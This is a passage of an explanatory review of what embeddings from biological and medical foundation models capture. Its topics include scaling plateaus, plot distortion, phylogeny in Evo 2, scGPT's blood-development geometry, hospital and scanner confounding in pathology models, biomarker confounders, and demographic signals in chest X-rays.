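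More training data may not improve these embeddings much. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026) drew training sets of different sizes and compositions from 22.2 million cells. They trained 400 models and ran 6,400 experiments, with and without fine-tuning. Performance tended to level off with training sets a fraction of the size of current ones, and they found no clear scaling law like those for language models. An earlier version of the study, with 375 models and 3,750 experiments, showed the same plateau.

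Chen and colleagues report a more favourable trend for Geneformer, which they tested on four tasks about genes, such as identifying the targets of the regulatory protein NOTCH1 and predicting which regulators are sensitive to the number of copies of their gene. The largest model, without fine-tuning, beat fully fine-tuned alternatives on all four. Both studies can be right, because Chen and colleagues enlarged the model as well as its training set, and the improvement may come from the model's size. Properties of genes may also be harder to learn than cell types, so performance on them may keep improving for longer.

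### Why clusters can mislead in a plot

Most readers see embeddings as a coloured scatter plot. The usual plotting methods, UMAP and t-SNE, place each cell on a plane and are designed to keep neighbours in the full data close together, but they cannot preserve all the distances between cells.

Suppose seven cell types are all equally different from one another. Seven points can all be the same distance apart in six or more dimensions, but in a plane at most three can. In any two-dimensional plot of the seven types, some pair will be at least twice as far apart as another pair. The plot will therefore make some types look closely related and others distant, although the data contain no such difference.

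Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing data from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two always distorts it badly, and that the resulting plots are counterproductive for exploratory analysis. They compared making these plots to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used unsuitable measures of quality. They concede that the plots do not preserve distances, but find that they convey useful information about which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class.

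The reply is convincing for neighbours and classes, but it does not answer the complaint about distances. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the errors to expect: exaggerated differences between clusters, lost information about how densely cells are packed, and developmental paths that do not exist. The false paths are the most serious for anyone looking for mechanisms, because a bridge between two clusters looks like one cell type turning into another.

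Methods can also rank differently in plots than in all dimensions. In Kedzierska and colleagues' plots of the pancreas data, scVI and Harmony appeared to mix the batches well. The variable genes ranked first only when the team measured mixing in all dimensions.

### Rebuilding gene activity from an embedding

Cell type is a coarse property, and an embedding could preserve it while losing everything else about a cell. Reconstruction is a more demanding test, in which researchers freeze the model and train a decoder to recover the activity of every gene from the embedding. This amounts to fitting thousands of probes at once.

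The 2026 benchmark *What information is preserved in latent cell embeddings?* applies this test to four pretrained models, including scGPT, and to PCA and autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and restore data. It uses three data sets, some from perturbation experiments and some observational, and scores the reconstructions on numerical accuracy and on how well they preserve biological signals. The benchmark is motivated by the many methods that simulate a change in a cell by moving its embedding in some direction and decoding the result. These methods need good reconstruction to produce plausible cells, but good reconstruction does not make the simulated change correct.

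*Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) compares a new model, GB-JEPA, with others by training the same type of decoder, with the same amount of supervision, on each model's frozen embeddings. Across eight data sets, GB-JEPA's embeddings gave the highest average correlation between true and reconstructed expression within each cell. They also did best at recovering the 50 most active genes, the activity of known pathways and each cell's nearest neighbours.

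The correlation within a cell is the easiest of these to score well on. Some genes are far more active than others in nearly every cell, so a decoder that returned the average profile for every cell could achieve a high correlation with no information about the individual cell. Recovering a cell's neighbours is better evidence, because that decoder would fail at it.

PCA is a strong competitor in reconstruction because, among all methods that compress data to k numbers with weighted sums and restore it with weighted sums, it has the smallest squared error on the data used to fit it. *Benchmarking Transcriptomics Foundation Models for Perturbation Analysis* (2024), which includes a linear decoding test, has the subtitle "one PCA still rules them all". A foundation model that reconstructs data less accurately than PCA may have discarded only noise or also a weak biological signal, and the overall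 error does not show which.

### Evolutionary distance in Evo 2

Some researchers have looked beyond separate classes and asked whether the distances between embeddings match a known biological structure. In August 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported finding the evolutionary tree of bacteria in Evo 2. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA and RNA to predict the next letter.

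*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes Goodfire's method and an attempt to repeat it. For each of more than 2,400 species, Goodfire ran 4,000-letter stretches of the genome through Evo2 and averaged the activity in layer 24 over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch. It then averaged across stretches to get one vector per species. Goodfire compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between species on an accepted evolutionary tree. It measured the vector distances directly, then along a curved surface by stepping between neighbouring species, and finally in a flat subspace trained to reproduce the tree distances.

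Two people ran the replication in four and a half days on one graphics processor. They used 2,458 species and found the same pattern, but it was much weaker.

| Distance compared with the evolutionary tree | Correlation, Goodfire | Correlation, repeat attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (cosine) distance | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Distance along the curved surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Distance in a trained ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

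The gap in the last row is wider than it looks, because Goodfire measured its correlation on branches of the tree held out of training, while the figure from the repeat attempt comes from the training data, which normally gives a higher correlation. The two researchers suspect that their choice of species explains the gap. The species came from three files of a public data set and may cover the tree unevenly. If so, the correlation depends heavily on which bacteria are included.

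It is also unclear how much the model adds. Related bacteria have similar DNA because they inherited it from a common ancestor. If evolution consisted only of single-letter changes at a steady rate, researchers could estimate the distance between two species by aligning their genomes and counting the differences. Averaging over many stretches of DNA prevents this letter-by-letter comparison, but it preserves the genome's overall composition, such as the proportion of G and C and the frequency of each short string, which tends to be similar in related species.

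A good control would represent each species by the frequencies of all 256 possible four-letter DNA strings and train the same ten-dimensional subspace on those frequencies. If the result on held-out branches came close to 0.98, the geometry of the embeddings would add little to a count of short strings. The replication attempt did not include this control.

Evo 2 may also have learned taxonomy from labels in its training data. According to the same account, one of the data sets used to train it has tags inserted into the DNA every 131,000 letters that give the organism's taxonomic classification. Learning to predict these tags, or the letters that follow them, could lead a model to represent taxonomy even if it discovered nothing about evolution from sequence alone.

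*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen et al., 2025) compared embeddings of protein sequences with simple distances. The study built evolutionary trees from the distances between embeddings and scored each tree's error from 0 (branching identical to a reference tree) to 1 (no agreement). On two large collections of trees, Evo 2's embeddings had an error of 0.84. Counting the positions at which two sequences differ gave 0.75 on both collections, and a standard method that first aligns the sequences gave 0.65 and 0.32.

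Unlike Goodfire's test, this one used individual proteins instead of whole-genome averages, and plain distances instead of a trained subspace. Evolutionary distance may therefore still be decodable from Evo 2's genome vectors, but the result is evidence against the stronger idea that the model naturally arranges sequences by ancestry. Ektefaie and colleagues also found that the training objective matters a lot. Their own small model, trained to reproduce evolutionary relationships, had errors of 0.73 and 0.58, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for the same design trained to fill in hidden letters.

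### Blood-cell development in scGPT

Goodfire's result inspired a similar search in scGPT, a cell model. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an automated system of AI agents to try dozens of hypotheses about the model's geometric structure. The one that passed all the preset tests concerned blood formation, in which stem cells develop step by step into red cells, T cells, monocytes and other types. Kendiukhov then turned this structure into a standalone algorithm and compared it with established methods.

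The algorithm takes a cell's activity in 1,200 genes and multiplies it by matrices from scGPT's attention layers. A small "adaptor" then reduces the result to ten numbers. The adaptor is trained to match a table of developmental distances, such as the number of steps between two cell types in a standard account of blood formation. A simple classifier predicts the cell's branch, stage or subtype from the ten numbers.

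Kendiukhov tested the algorithm on cells not used to train the adaptor. The table below compares the version trained on individual cells with four of the alternatives. The two accuracy columns are averages over classes. The subtype columns give the chance that the method correctly ranks a random pair of cells, one of each type, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the absolute rank correlation between the method's ordering of cells and their known developmental depth.

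| Method | Branch accuracy | Stage accuracy | CD4 or CD8 T cell | Monocyte or macrophage | Developmental order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm extracted from scGPT | 0.828 | 0.552 | 0.867 | 0.951 | 0.439 |
| Raw activity of 1,200 genes | 0.826 | 0.567 | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.266 |
| PCA, ten components | 0.733 | 0.503 | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.259 |
| scVI, ten numbers | 0.793 | 0.512 | 0.849 | 0.916 | 0.274 |
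| Palantir, which orders cells by development | 0.759 | 0.423 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.331 |

Raw gene activity matches the algorithm on branches and does slightly better on stages, and PCA comes close on monocytes and macrophages. The algorithm's clear advantage is in developmental order. But the adaptor, unlike the other four methods, learned from developmental distances, and the score measures agreement with developmental depth from the same account of blood formation.

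There is a further difficulty in crediting the result to scGPT. Multiplying by the model's matrices is a linear operation, and so is the adaptor. The ten numbers z are therefore a linear function of gene activity,

z = xM + c,

for some matrix M with 1,200 rows and ten columns. In principle, the same adaptor could learn M directly from gene activity without using scGPT at all. Training it that way, or on random matrices in place of scGPT's, would show what the model contributes. scGPT's matrices may well help in practice, since the adaptor learned from only 6,925 cells and a good starting arrangement matters most when data are scarce.

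Kendiukhov trained a neural network directly on gene activity to predict the labels. It was more accurate than the extracted algorithm on stages (0.504 against 0.468 in that comparison) but did worse on both subtype tests. A second network, trained on scGPT's ordinary cell embeddings, did worse than the first on branches (0.810 against 0.818), stages (0.403 against 0.504) and T-cell subtypes (0.817 against 0.827). It did better only on monocytes and macrophages (0.946 against 0.920).

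The geometry is unsurprising given what biologists already see in the raw data. Gilpin notes that blood cells of mixed maturity form a well-known pitchfork shape, running from stem cells to red or white cells, and that gene-expression data typically vary along roughly ten dimensions. Kendiukhov estimates that the structure in scGPT has eight to ten dimensions. The pitchfork in the model shows that training preserved a prominent pattern in the data.

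The structure carries over to some new data. On an independent collection of immune cells from seven cohorts, the distances correlated with developmental distances at 0.50 without retraining. On a small lung data set, the correlation for held-out branches was only 0.058, even after the adaptor was refitted. The very small p-values in the main comparison should be read cautiously because its 88 test splits reuse the same 15 donors, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

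Here too, a low-dimensional view was misleading, because CD4 and CD8 T cells appeared to overlap in three dimensions (separation score 0.646) but were better separated in all ten (0.822).

### Patients

A cluster of patients is harder to check than a cluster of cells, because diseases seldom have an agreed list of subtypes to compare it with. Researchers who cluster embeddings of health records often point to differences in survival or complications between the clusters. This is weak evidence of distinct subtypes, since a clustering algorithm will also divide a single continuous scale into groups that differ in outcome.

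Suppose that a disease has no subtypes. Patients differ only in severity, which follows a bell curve, and the risk of death doubles with each standard deviation. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, will still put about 27% of patients in a mild group, 46% in a middle group and 27% in a severe group if it is set to find three clusters. Patients in the severe group will die more than five times as often as those in the mild group. The clusters will also reappear in new samples, because the bell curve has the same shape there.

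Better evidence would be a difference between clusters that severity cannot explain, such as a drug helping one cluster and harming another in a randomised trial. Genetic differences would also count, if the embedding did not include genetic data and ancestry did not explain them. Differences in diagnosis or prescription codes are much less informative, because the model built the embedding from those codes.

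Probes and related tools can also suggest what a patient-level prediction depends on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with chemical marks on them called methylation. Prima Mente's researchers combined each person's fragment embeddings into one vector and trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from these vectors. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

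Goodfire's probes accurately predicted both methylation and fragment length from the embeddings. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder to split the embeddings into features, and scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The classifier therefore seemed to depend mainly on something other than methylation, although the probe results and earlier research linking methylation to Alzheimer's might have suggested otherwise.

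To test this idea without the model, Goodfire computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. It kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that it selected most consistently when resampling the training data, and fitted a simple classifier to them. In 25 people from a separate cohort, the classifier had a 0.78 chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A classifier built in the same way from methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). The intervals overlap widely, so the apparent advantage of fragment length could be due to chance.

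Goodfire's final classifier also used methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from. When Goodfire tested it on people with Parkinson's disease, it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned how one study collected its samples would also fail on samples from another. How blood is handled affects fragment length, because white cells that burst in a stored sample release long pieces of DNA. Goodfire ranked the measurements within each person to reduce such effects, but it acknowledges that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's only because it correlates with confounders.

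## How much of an embedding reflects the hospital, the scanner or the routine of care

The way a laboratory handles a sample can affect its embedding, as Goodfire suspected of its blood data. Differences between sequencing batches can also affect cell embeddings. Researchers have studied the problem most systematically in tissue images, where they can label each patch with its hospital and check whether patches group by hospital or by disease.

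To make a slide, technicians preserve the tissue, cut it into thin sections and stain it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The colours depend on the thickness of the section, the strength of the dyes and the time in each bath. Scanner models also differ in colour balance, sharpness and pixel size. A laboratory tends to keep the same protocol and scanner for years, so its slides share a recognisable look.

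Training can encourage an image model to keep the effects of a slide's stain and scanner in its embeddings. When the model learns to match two altered copies of a patch, the stain and scanner they share help it tell the pair apart from other patches. Developers alter the colours during training to discourage this, but slides from different laboratories differ in more than colour.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used Phikon-v2, a pathology foundation model, to embed lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals, then clustered the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of tumour at 0.00. Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches merged into one cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and their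 patches formed separate clouds. Here the scanner seems to affect the embeddings more than anything else about the hospital does.

Embeddings also differ between slides from a single hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies from one hospital, each from a different patient. A classifier trained on the embeddings identified the slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some of this signal is biological, since patients' tissue differs. But classifiers trained to grade the cancer were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on new slides than on new patches from their training slides, so much of what they learned did not carry over to other patients.

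### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a simple measure of whether biology or the hospital dominates an embedding. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same hospital. The robustness index is the first total divided by the second, summed over all patches. A value of 1.0 means that the two are in balance, and higher values mean that cancer type dominates.

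Many neighbours share both the cancer type and the hospital, and they reveal nothing about which of the two brought them close. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, therefore changed the definition. As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, the new index uses only neighbours that match on one of the two:

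index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and OS is the number with other biology from the same hospital. This version runs from 0 to 1, with balance at 0.5.

Suppose that a breast-cancer patch has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Same hospital | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Another cancer | 3 | 1 |

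Six neighbours share the cancer type and seven share the hospital, so the 2025 ratio from de Jong and colleagues is 6/7, or 0.86. Two neighbours share only the cancer type (SO) and three share only the hospital (OS), so the newer index from Kömen and colleagues is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. Both scores show that more neighbours match on hospital than on cancer type. The two measures always agree on which match is more common if they use the same neighbours, because each depends on whether SO exceeds OS. However, they can differ in how far from balance they appear. If another 40 neighbours matched on both cancer type and hospital, the ratio would rise to 46/47, or 0.98, while the index would stay at 0.40. A score of 0.9 is poor for the ratio, which balances at 1, but good for the index, which balances at 0.5.

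de Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches, which covered five cancer types from five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1.0, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow reached 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A linear probe identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all ten. The one exception in the study, at 69%, was an eleventh network that the team added for comparison, which its developers had trained on a small set of images of a single tissue.

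The index is a ratio, so it does not measure how much biology an embedding contains. In this data set the cancer types and the centres have the same mix of sizes, so an embedding of random numbers would score about 1.0, higher than nine of the ten foundation models. A user needs both the index and a measure of accuracy.

de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each patch the commonest label among its neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, a fifth of the neighbours behind a wrong answer should come from the patch's own centre if centres had no influence. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

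They also found that when a model predicted cancer type more accurately, the centre tended to be easier to predict from it too, and asked whether the cancer predictions might depend on the centre. That is unlikely to be the main explanation. Someone who knew only the centre could guess the cancer type correctly 25% of the time, no better than by always guessing breast cancer, whereas a probe on Phikon-v2 reached 83%. The two accuracies may rise together because a more detailed embedding preserves more of everything in the image. Accuracy could also be overestimated if patches from the same slide appeared in both the training and the test data.

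Kömen and colleagues extended the audit to 20 models. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, scores on the newer index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Model size helps less reliably than training data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models on eleven realistic kinds of image change. All the foundation models withstood the changes better than older networks, but mid-sized models did as well as or better than larger ones.

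### Vulnerable patches in the best models

An average can hide patches for which the hospital still dominates. Grisi and colleagues found that the newer index also ignores many patches entirely, because their nearest neighbours match on both labels or on neither. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to a model's score. They proposed a margin that exists for every patch:

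margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Here d_SO is the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital. A positive margin means that the patches with the same biology are closer. The median for Virchow2 was 0.20, so for a typical patch the neighbours from the same hospital were 1.5 times as far away as those with the same biology.

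All 20 pathology models had patches with negative margins. Biology did not dominate in 9% of patches for GenBio-PathFM, 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L. Hibou-L still separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, because a nearest-neighbour classifier can find helpful examples from the same hospital. That accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the model would perform at a new hospital.

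Grisi and colleagues also included a model trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly less accurate at recognising tumour. Specialised training had therefore improved tumour recognition in many models but also made the hospital more prominent in their embeddings.

Whole-slide models, which combine thousands of patches into one embedding, have the same weakness. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only one had a positive median margin, and the centre could be decoded almost perfectly from the embeddings of all four.

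### When a prediction uses the hospital

A model can encode the hospital without any harm to a prediction made from its embedding. Suppose that an embedding h is the sum of a part u that depends on the tissue and a part that depends on the hospital:

h = u + s·v,

where s is 0 for one hospital and 1 for the other, and v is the direction in which their embeddings differ. A classifier computes the score w·h. If a technician moved the same tissue from one hospital to the other, the score would change by w·v. When w·v is zero, the classifier does not use the hospital at all, even if a probe can identify it every time.

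Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on nine slides. The source slide could be identified most accurately (90%) from the embeddings of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, but HistoEncoder was also the best at grading cancer on new slides (60%). Nine slides are too few to say much about hospitals in general, but the result shows that strong slide-specific information in an embedding does not rule out comparatively good generalisation.

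Whether w·v ends up near zero depends on the training data. A classifier can lower its training error by using the hospital as a clue if one hospital supplies most of the cancers, but not if all hospitals contribute the same mix of diagnoses. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* by varying the mix. They trained slide-level classifiers on embeddings from six models, in four tasks with two hospitals each, and measured the link between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V. V is 0.5 if 30 of 40 slides from one hospital and 10 of 40 from the other are malignant, and 1 if one hospital supplies all the malignant slides and the other all the benign ones. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were never linked.

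Accuracy fell as V rose, across models and data sets, so the hospital signal affects slide-level predictions. Most combinations of model and data set lost substantial accuracy at high V. CONCH and KEEP, which learned from images paired with text, lost relatively little on breast cancer. With the same method of combining patches, CONCH's balanced accuracy averaged 85.0% over the whole range of V and the four tasks, compared with 67.3% for Kaiko, the weakest model. These averages also reflect how accurate the models were before the researchers introduced any bias.

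At V = 1, hospital and diagnosis correspond exactly in the training data, so a classifier that relies on tumour features and one that relies on scanner differences fit equally well. The embedding still influences which of the two is learned. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy in a similar test (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three data sets). The relationship was weaker for hospitals absent from training (0.64 to 0.85), because performance there also depends on unfamiliar differences in the images.

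In ordinary data, the link between hospital clustering and accuracy is harder to see. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Models whose embeddings clustered more by hospital classified tumours less accurately, and the clustering explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a simple classifier and 35% for a trained one. With only eight models, this could easily reflect differences in general quality. PLIP, which had the strongest clustering, learned from images and text collected on Twitter and may be a weaker model overall.

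### How far repair goes

Stain normalisation adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, found that it slightly helped or slightly harmed existing models when they classified tissue from a new hospital. It helped more when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, but did not solve the problem.

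Correcting the embeddings after they are computed has also worked poorly. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a method from genetics that removes differences in average and spread between hospitals while trying to preserve biological variation. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a correction of this type and still saw performance drop between centres.

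de Jong and colleagues offer a reason. Hospitals treat different patients, so the direction that separates hospitals probably overlaps with directions that represent disease. Suppose that one coordinate rises with tumour severity, which averages 3 at a cancer centre and 1 at a local hospital, and that the cancer centre's stain adds another 1. The hospital averages are then 4 and 1. Subtracting each hospital's average removes the stain's contribution, but it also removes the real difference of 2 in severity. A method that knew each patient's severity could avoid this, but researchers often want the embedding precisely because they do not know which biological variables matter.

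Changing the model works better. Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology models, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. In Phikon-v2, the match between clusters and hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while the match between clusters and tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning used no images from the five hospitals. But the original Phikon still scored only 0.24 on those hospitals' images after fine-tuning, which means its embeddings reflected the hospital much more than the biology.

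The repair caused no general loss of biological signal. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Both gains are much smaller than the company's headline figure of 43%, which comes from the models' rankings. Some individual results worsened. For example, GenBio-PathFM became less accurate at predicting gene activity in melanoma (0.672 to 0.647), and UNI2-h lost 0.8 points on linear probes. The repair may also have removed biological signal that none of the benchmarks test.

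Smaller interventions may also help. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a compact add-on using strongly altered images and found fewer signs in the features of which data set an image came from. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) reports controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours in which adding a few slides with varied stains to the training data made classifiers more robust. Such experiments are useful because the tissue stays the same while the stain or scanner changes. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate staining changes of known size, so that researchers can connect a drop in performance to a measurable property of the stain.

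Zhang and colleagues took a more radical approach with GLMP, a system that builds embeddings from written descriptions of the tissue. It uses Virchow2 to group similar patches from a slide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, then describes the tissue in each group, with instructions to ignore colour and brightness. A text model turns each description into an embedding, and the embedding of a patch is a weighted average of these group embeddings.

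On lymph-node images, a probe could identify the hospital from GLMP's embeddings only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the pathology models' embeddings, accuracy was above 99%. When Zhang and colleagues also asked the language model to describe the staining, the hospital became much easier to identify, which supports their view that the wording filters out information about the hospital.

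They also trained classifiers on data in which one hospital supplied all the normal tissue and the other all the tumours, then swapped the hospitals in the test data. A classifier that relied on the hospital would get nearly everything backwards. Without stain normalisation, the pathology models did this, and their AUROC scores were near zero. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. GLMP's predictions stayed almost perfect.

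Despite this robustness, some pathology models beat GLMP on lung-cancer slides when the training and test data included the same hospitals. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash cut accuracy on lymph nodes from 0.91 to 0.74, so newer language models may improve GLMP. A deeper limitation is that the embedding can contain only what is in the descriptions, apart from the weights that Virchow2 supplies. If a tissue pattern predicts treatment response but pathologists have no name for it, the description will probably omit it.

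### When the confounder is biological

Some confounders are part of the tumour, so changing the stain or scanner cannot remove them. Researchers often train models to predict mutations from stained slides, hoping to replace slow and expensive molecular tests. But mutations occur together and are associated with visible properties such as grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks.

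*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The study measured which biomarkers occurred together, then tested whether a model could still predict one biomarker among patients with the same value of another.

In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive DNA caused by faulty repair. Models were substantially less accurate at predicting either one among tumours that had the same status for the other. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment, because MSI makes a response to immunotherapy more likely, whereas doctors treat a particular BRAF mutation with drugs that block the altered protein.

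Tumour grade can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of high-grade tumours and 20% of low-grade tumours have a mutation, and the two grades are equally common. A model that detected only the grade would have an AUROC of 0.80 for the mutation. Among high-grade tumours alone, its AUROC would be 0.50, because it would give them all the same prediction.

The actual results lie between these extremes. In their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), Dawood and colleagues report tests on embeddings from TITAN, a whole-slide foundation model. They trained a separate classifier for each biomarker and another to predict several at once. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for mutations of TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, in endometrial cancer.

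| Patients | Classifier | All tumours | High-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Original cohort | Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| External cohort | One biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| External cohort | Several biomarkers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In the original cohort, most of the signal remained among high-grade tumours, so the classifiers had learned more than grade. In the external cohort, where grade and mutation were related differently, the classifier for one biomarker did little better than guessing on high-grade tumours. Training on several biomarkers together reduced this problem but did not remove it. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025) reports that a multi-target model beat single-target models for some mutations, and uses the model to study the tissue patterns that biomarkers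 share.

A drop within a grade does not prove that the model learned something spurious. If a TP53 mutation helps make a tumour high-grade, grade is part of the mutation's effect on the tissue, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. But many other events can also produce a high-grade tumour, and an embedding direction that tracks them all is a poor measure of TP53 mutation, whether or not the mutation raises the grade.

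The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that, for some biomarkers, AI models scored just over 80%, against about 75% for grade alone. In colorectal cancer, *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (2023) reports that a model given only age, gender, organ and the side of the bowel predicted mutations in NRAS and PIK3CA about as well as the image models did. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot replace molecular tests but could help decide which patients to test first.

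### The routine of care in health records

Clinicians don't measure every patient on a fixed schedule. A blood test appears in a health record only if a clinician ordered it, so its presence usually indicates something about what the clinician suspected, and its timing may show how urgent the matter seemed.

*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined laboratory tests and survival in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, whether a clinician had ordered the test was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. In 118 of the 174 tests (68%) for which the paper compared timing with results, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

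A model that learns to predict the next code in a record is likely to represent such patterns because they help it predict. Two patients may have similar embeddings because their diseases are similar, or because their doctors followed the same routine. One consequence appeared in the diabetes example from Deep Patient, where routine screening made the test uninformative. Another is that records made late in a hospital stay can reveal whether the patient died.

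These signals can be useful for prediction because they summarise the judgement of people who examined the patient, but they stop working when practice changes. Suppose doctors order a test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 die, compared with 18 of the other 900. The risk of death is 20% among patients with an order and 2% among the rest. If the hospital then decides to test everyone, a model that still relies on the order will assign a 20% risk to all 1,000 patients, although only 3.8% will die. The order never affected survival in this example, so it was not a mechanistic state of the patient.

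Missing results still reflect clinicians' decisions about which tests to order, so removing the orders from the data is not an easy solution. To measure how much the results add, researchers can train one model on which tests were done and when, and another on the same data plus the results. They can also test a model at a hospital with different ordering habits. If a direction in the embedding thought to represent disease shifts when only those habits differ, it partly represents the habits.

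### Race, sex and age in medical images

Scans can also reveal patient characteristics other than the disease of interest. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and predicting it from disease labels gave 0.61, so neither could explain the result. The networks could still predict race from heavily filtered images, and the researchers found no single visible feature responsible.

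These networks learned race directly from images, so the information is available, but a model trained for something else may not keep it. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared how an existing foundation model's embeddings of 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients were distributed across sexes and racial groups. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, versus four of 12 for an ordinary network trained to detect disease. Some of the differences lay along directions that mainly represented disease.

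Classifiers built on the foundation model also performed worse for some groups. For example, performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. This is concerning, but it does not show that the classifiers used race. The groups may differ in age, disease severity or how common the disease is, and any of these could affect both the embedding and the accuracy.

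Another study by Glocker and colleagues, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), addresses that problem partly by resampling the test patients so that the groups have similar ages and rates of disease. This removed part of the gap in error rates between groups. The study also concludes that training a new output layer to predict race from a disease model's features, which is essentially a probe, is not enough to show that the model uses race.

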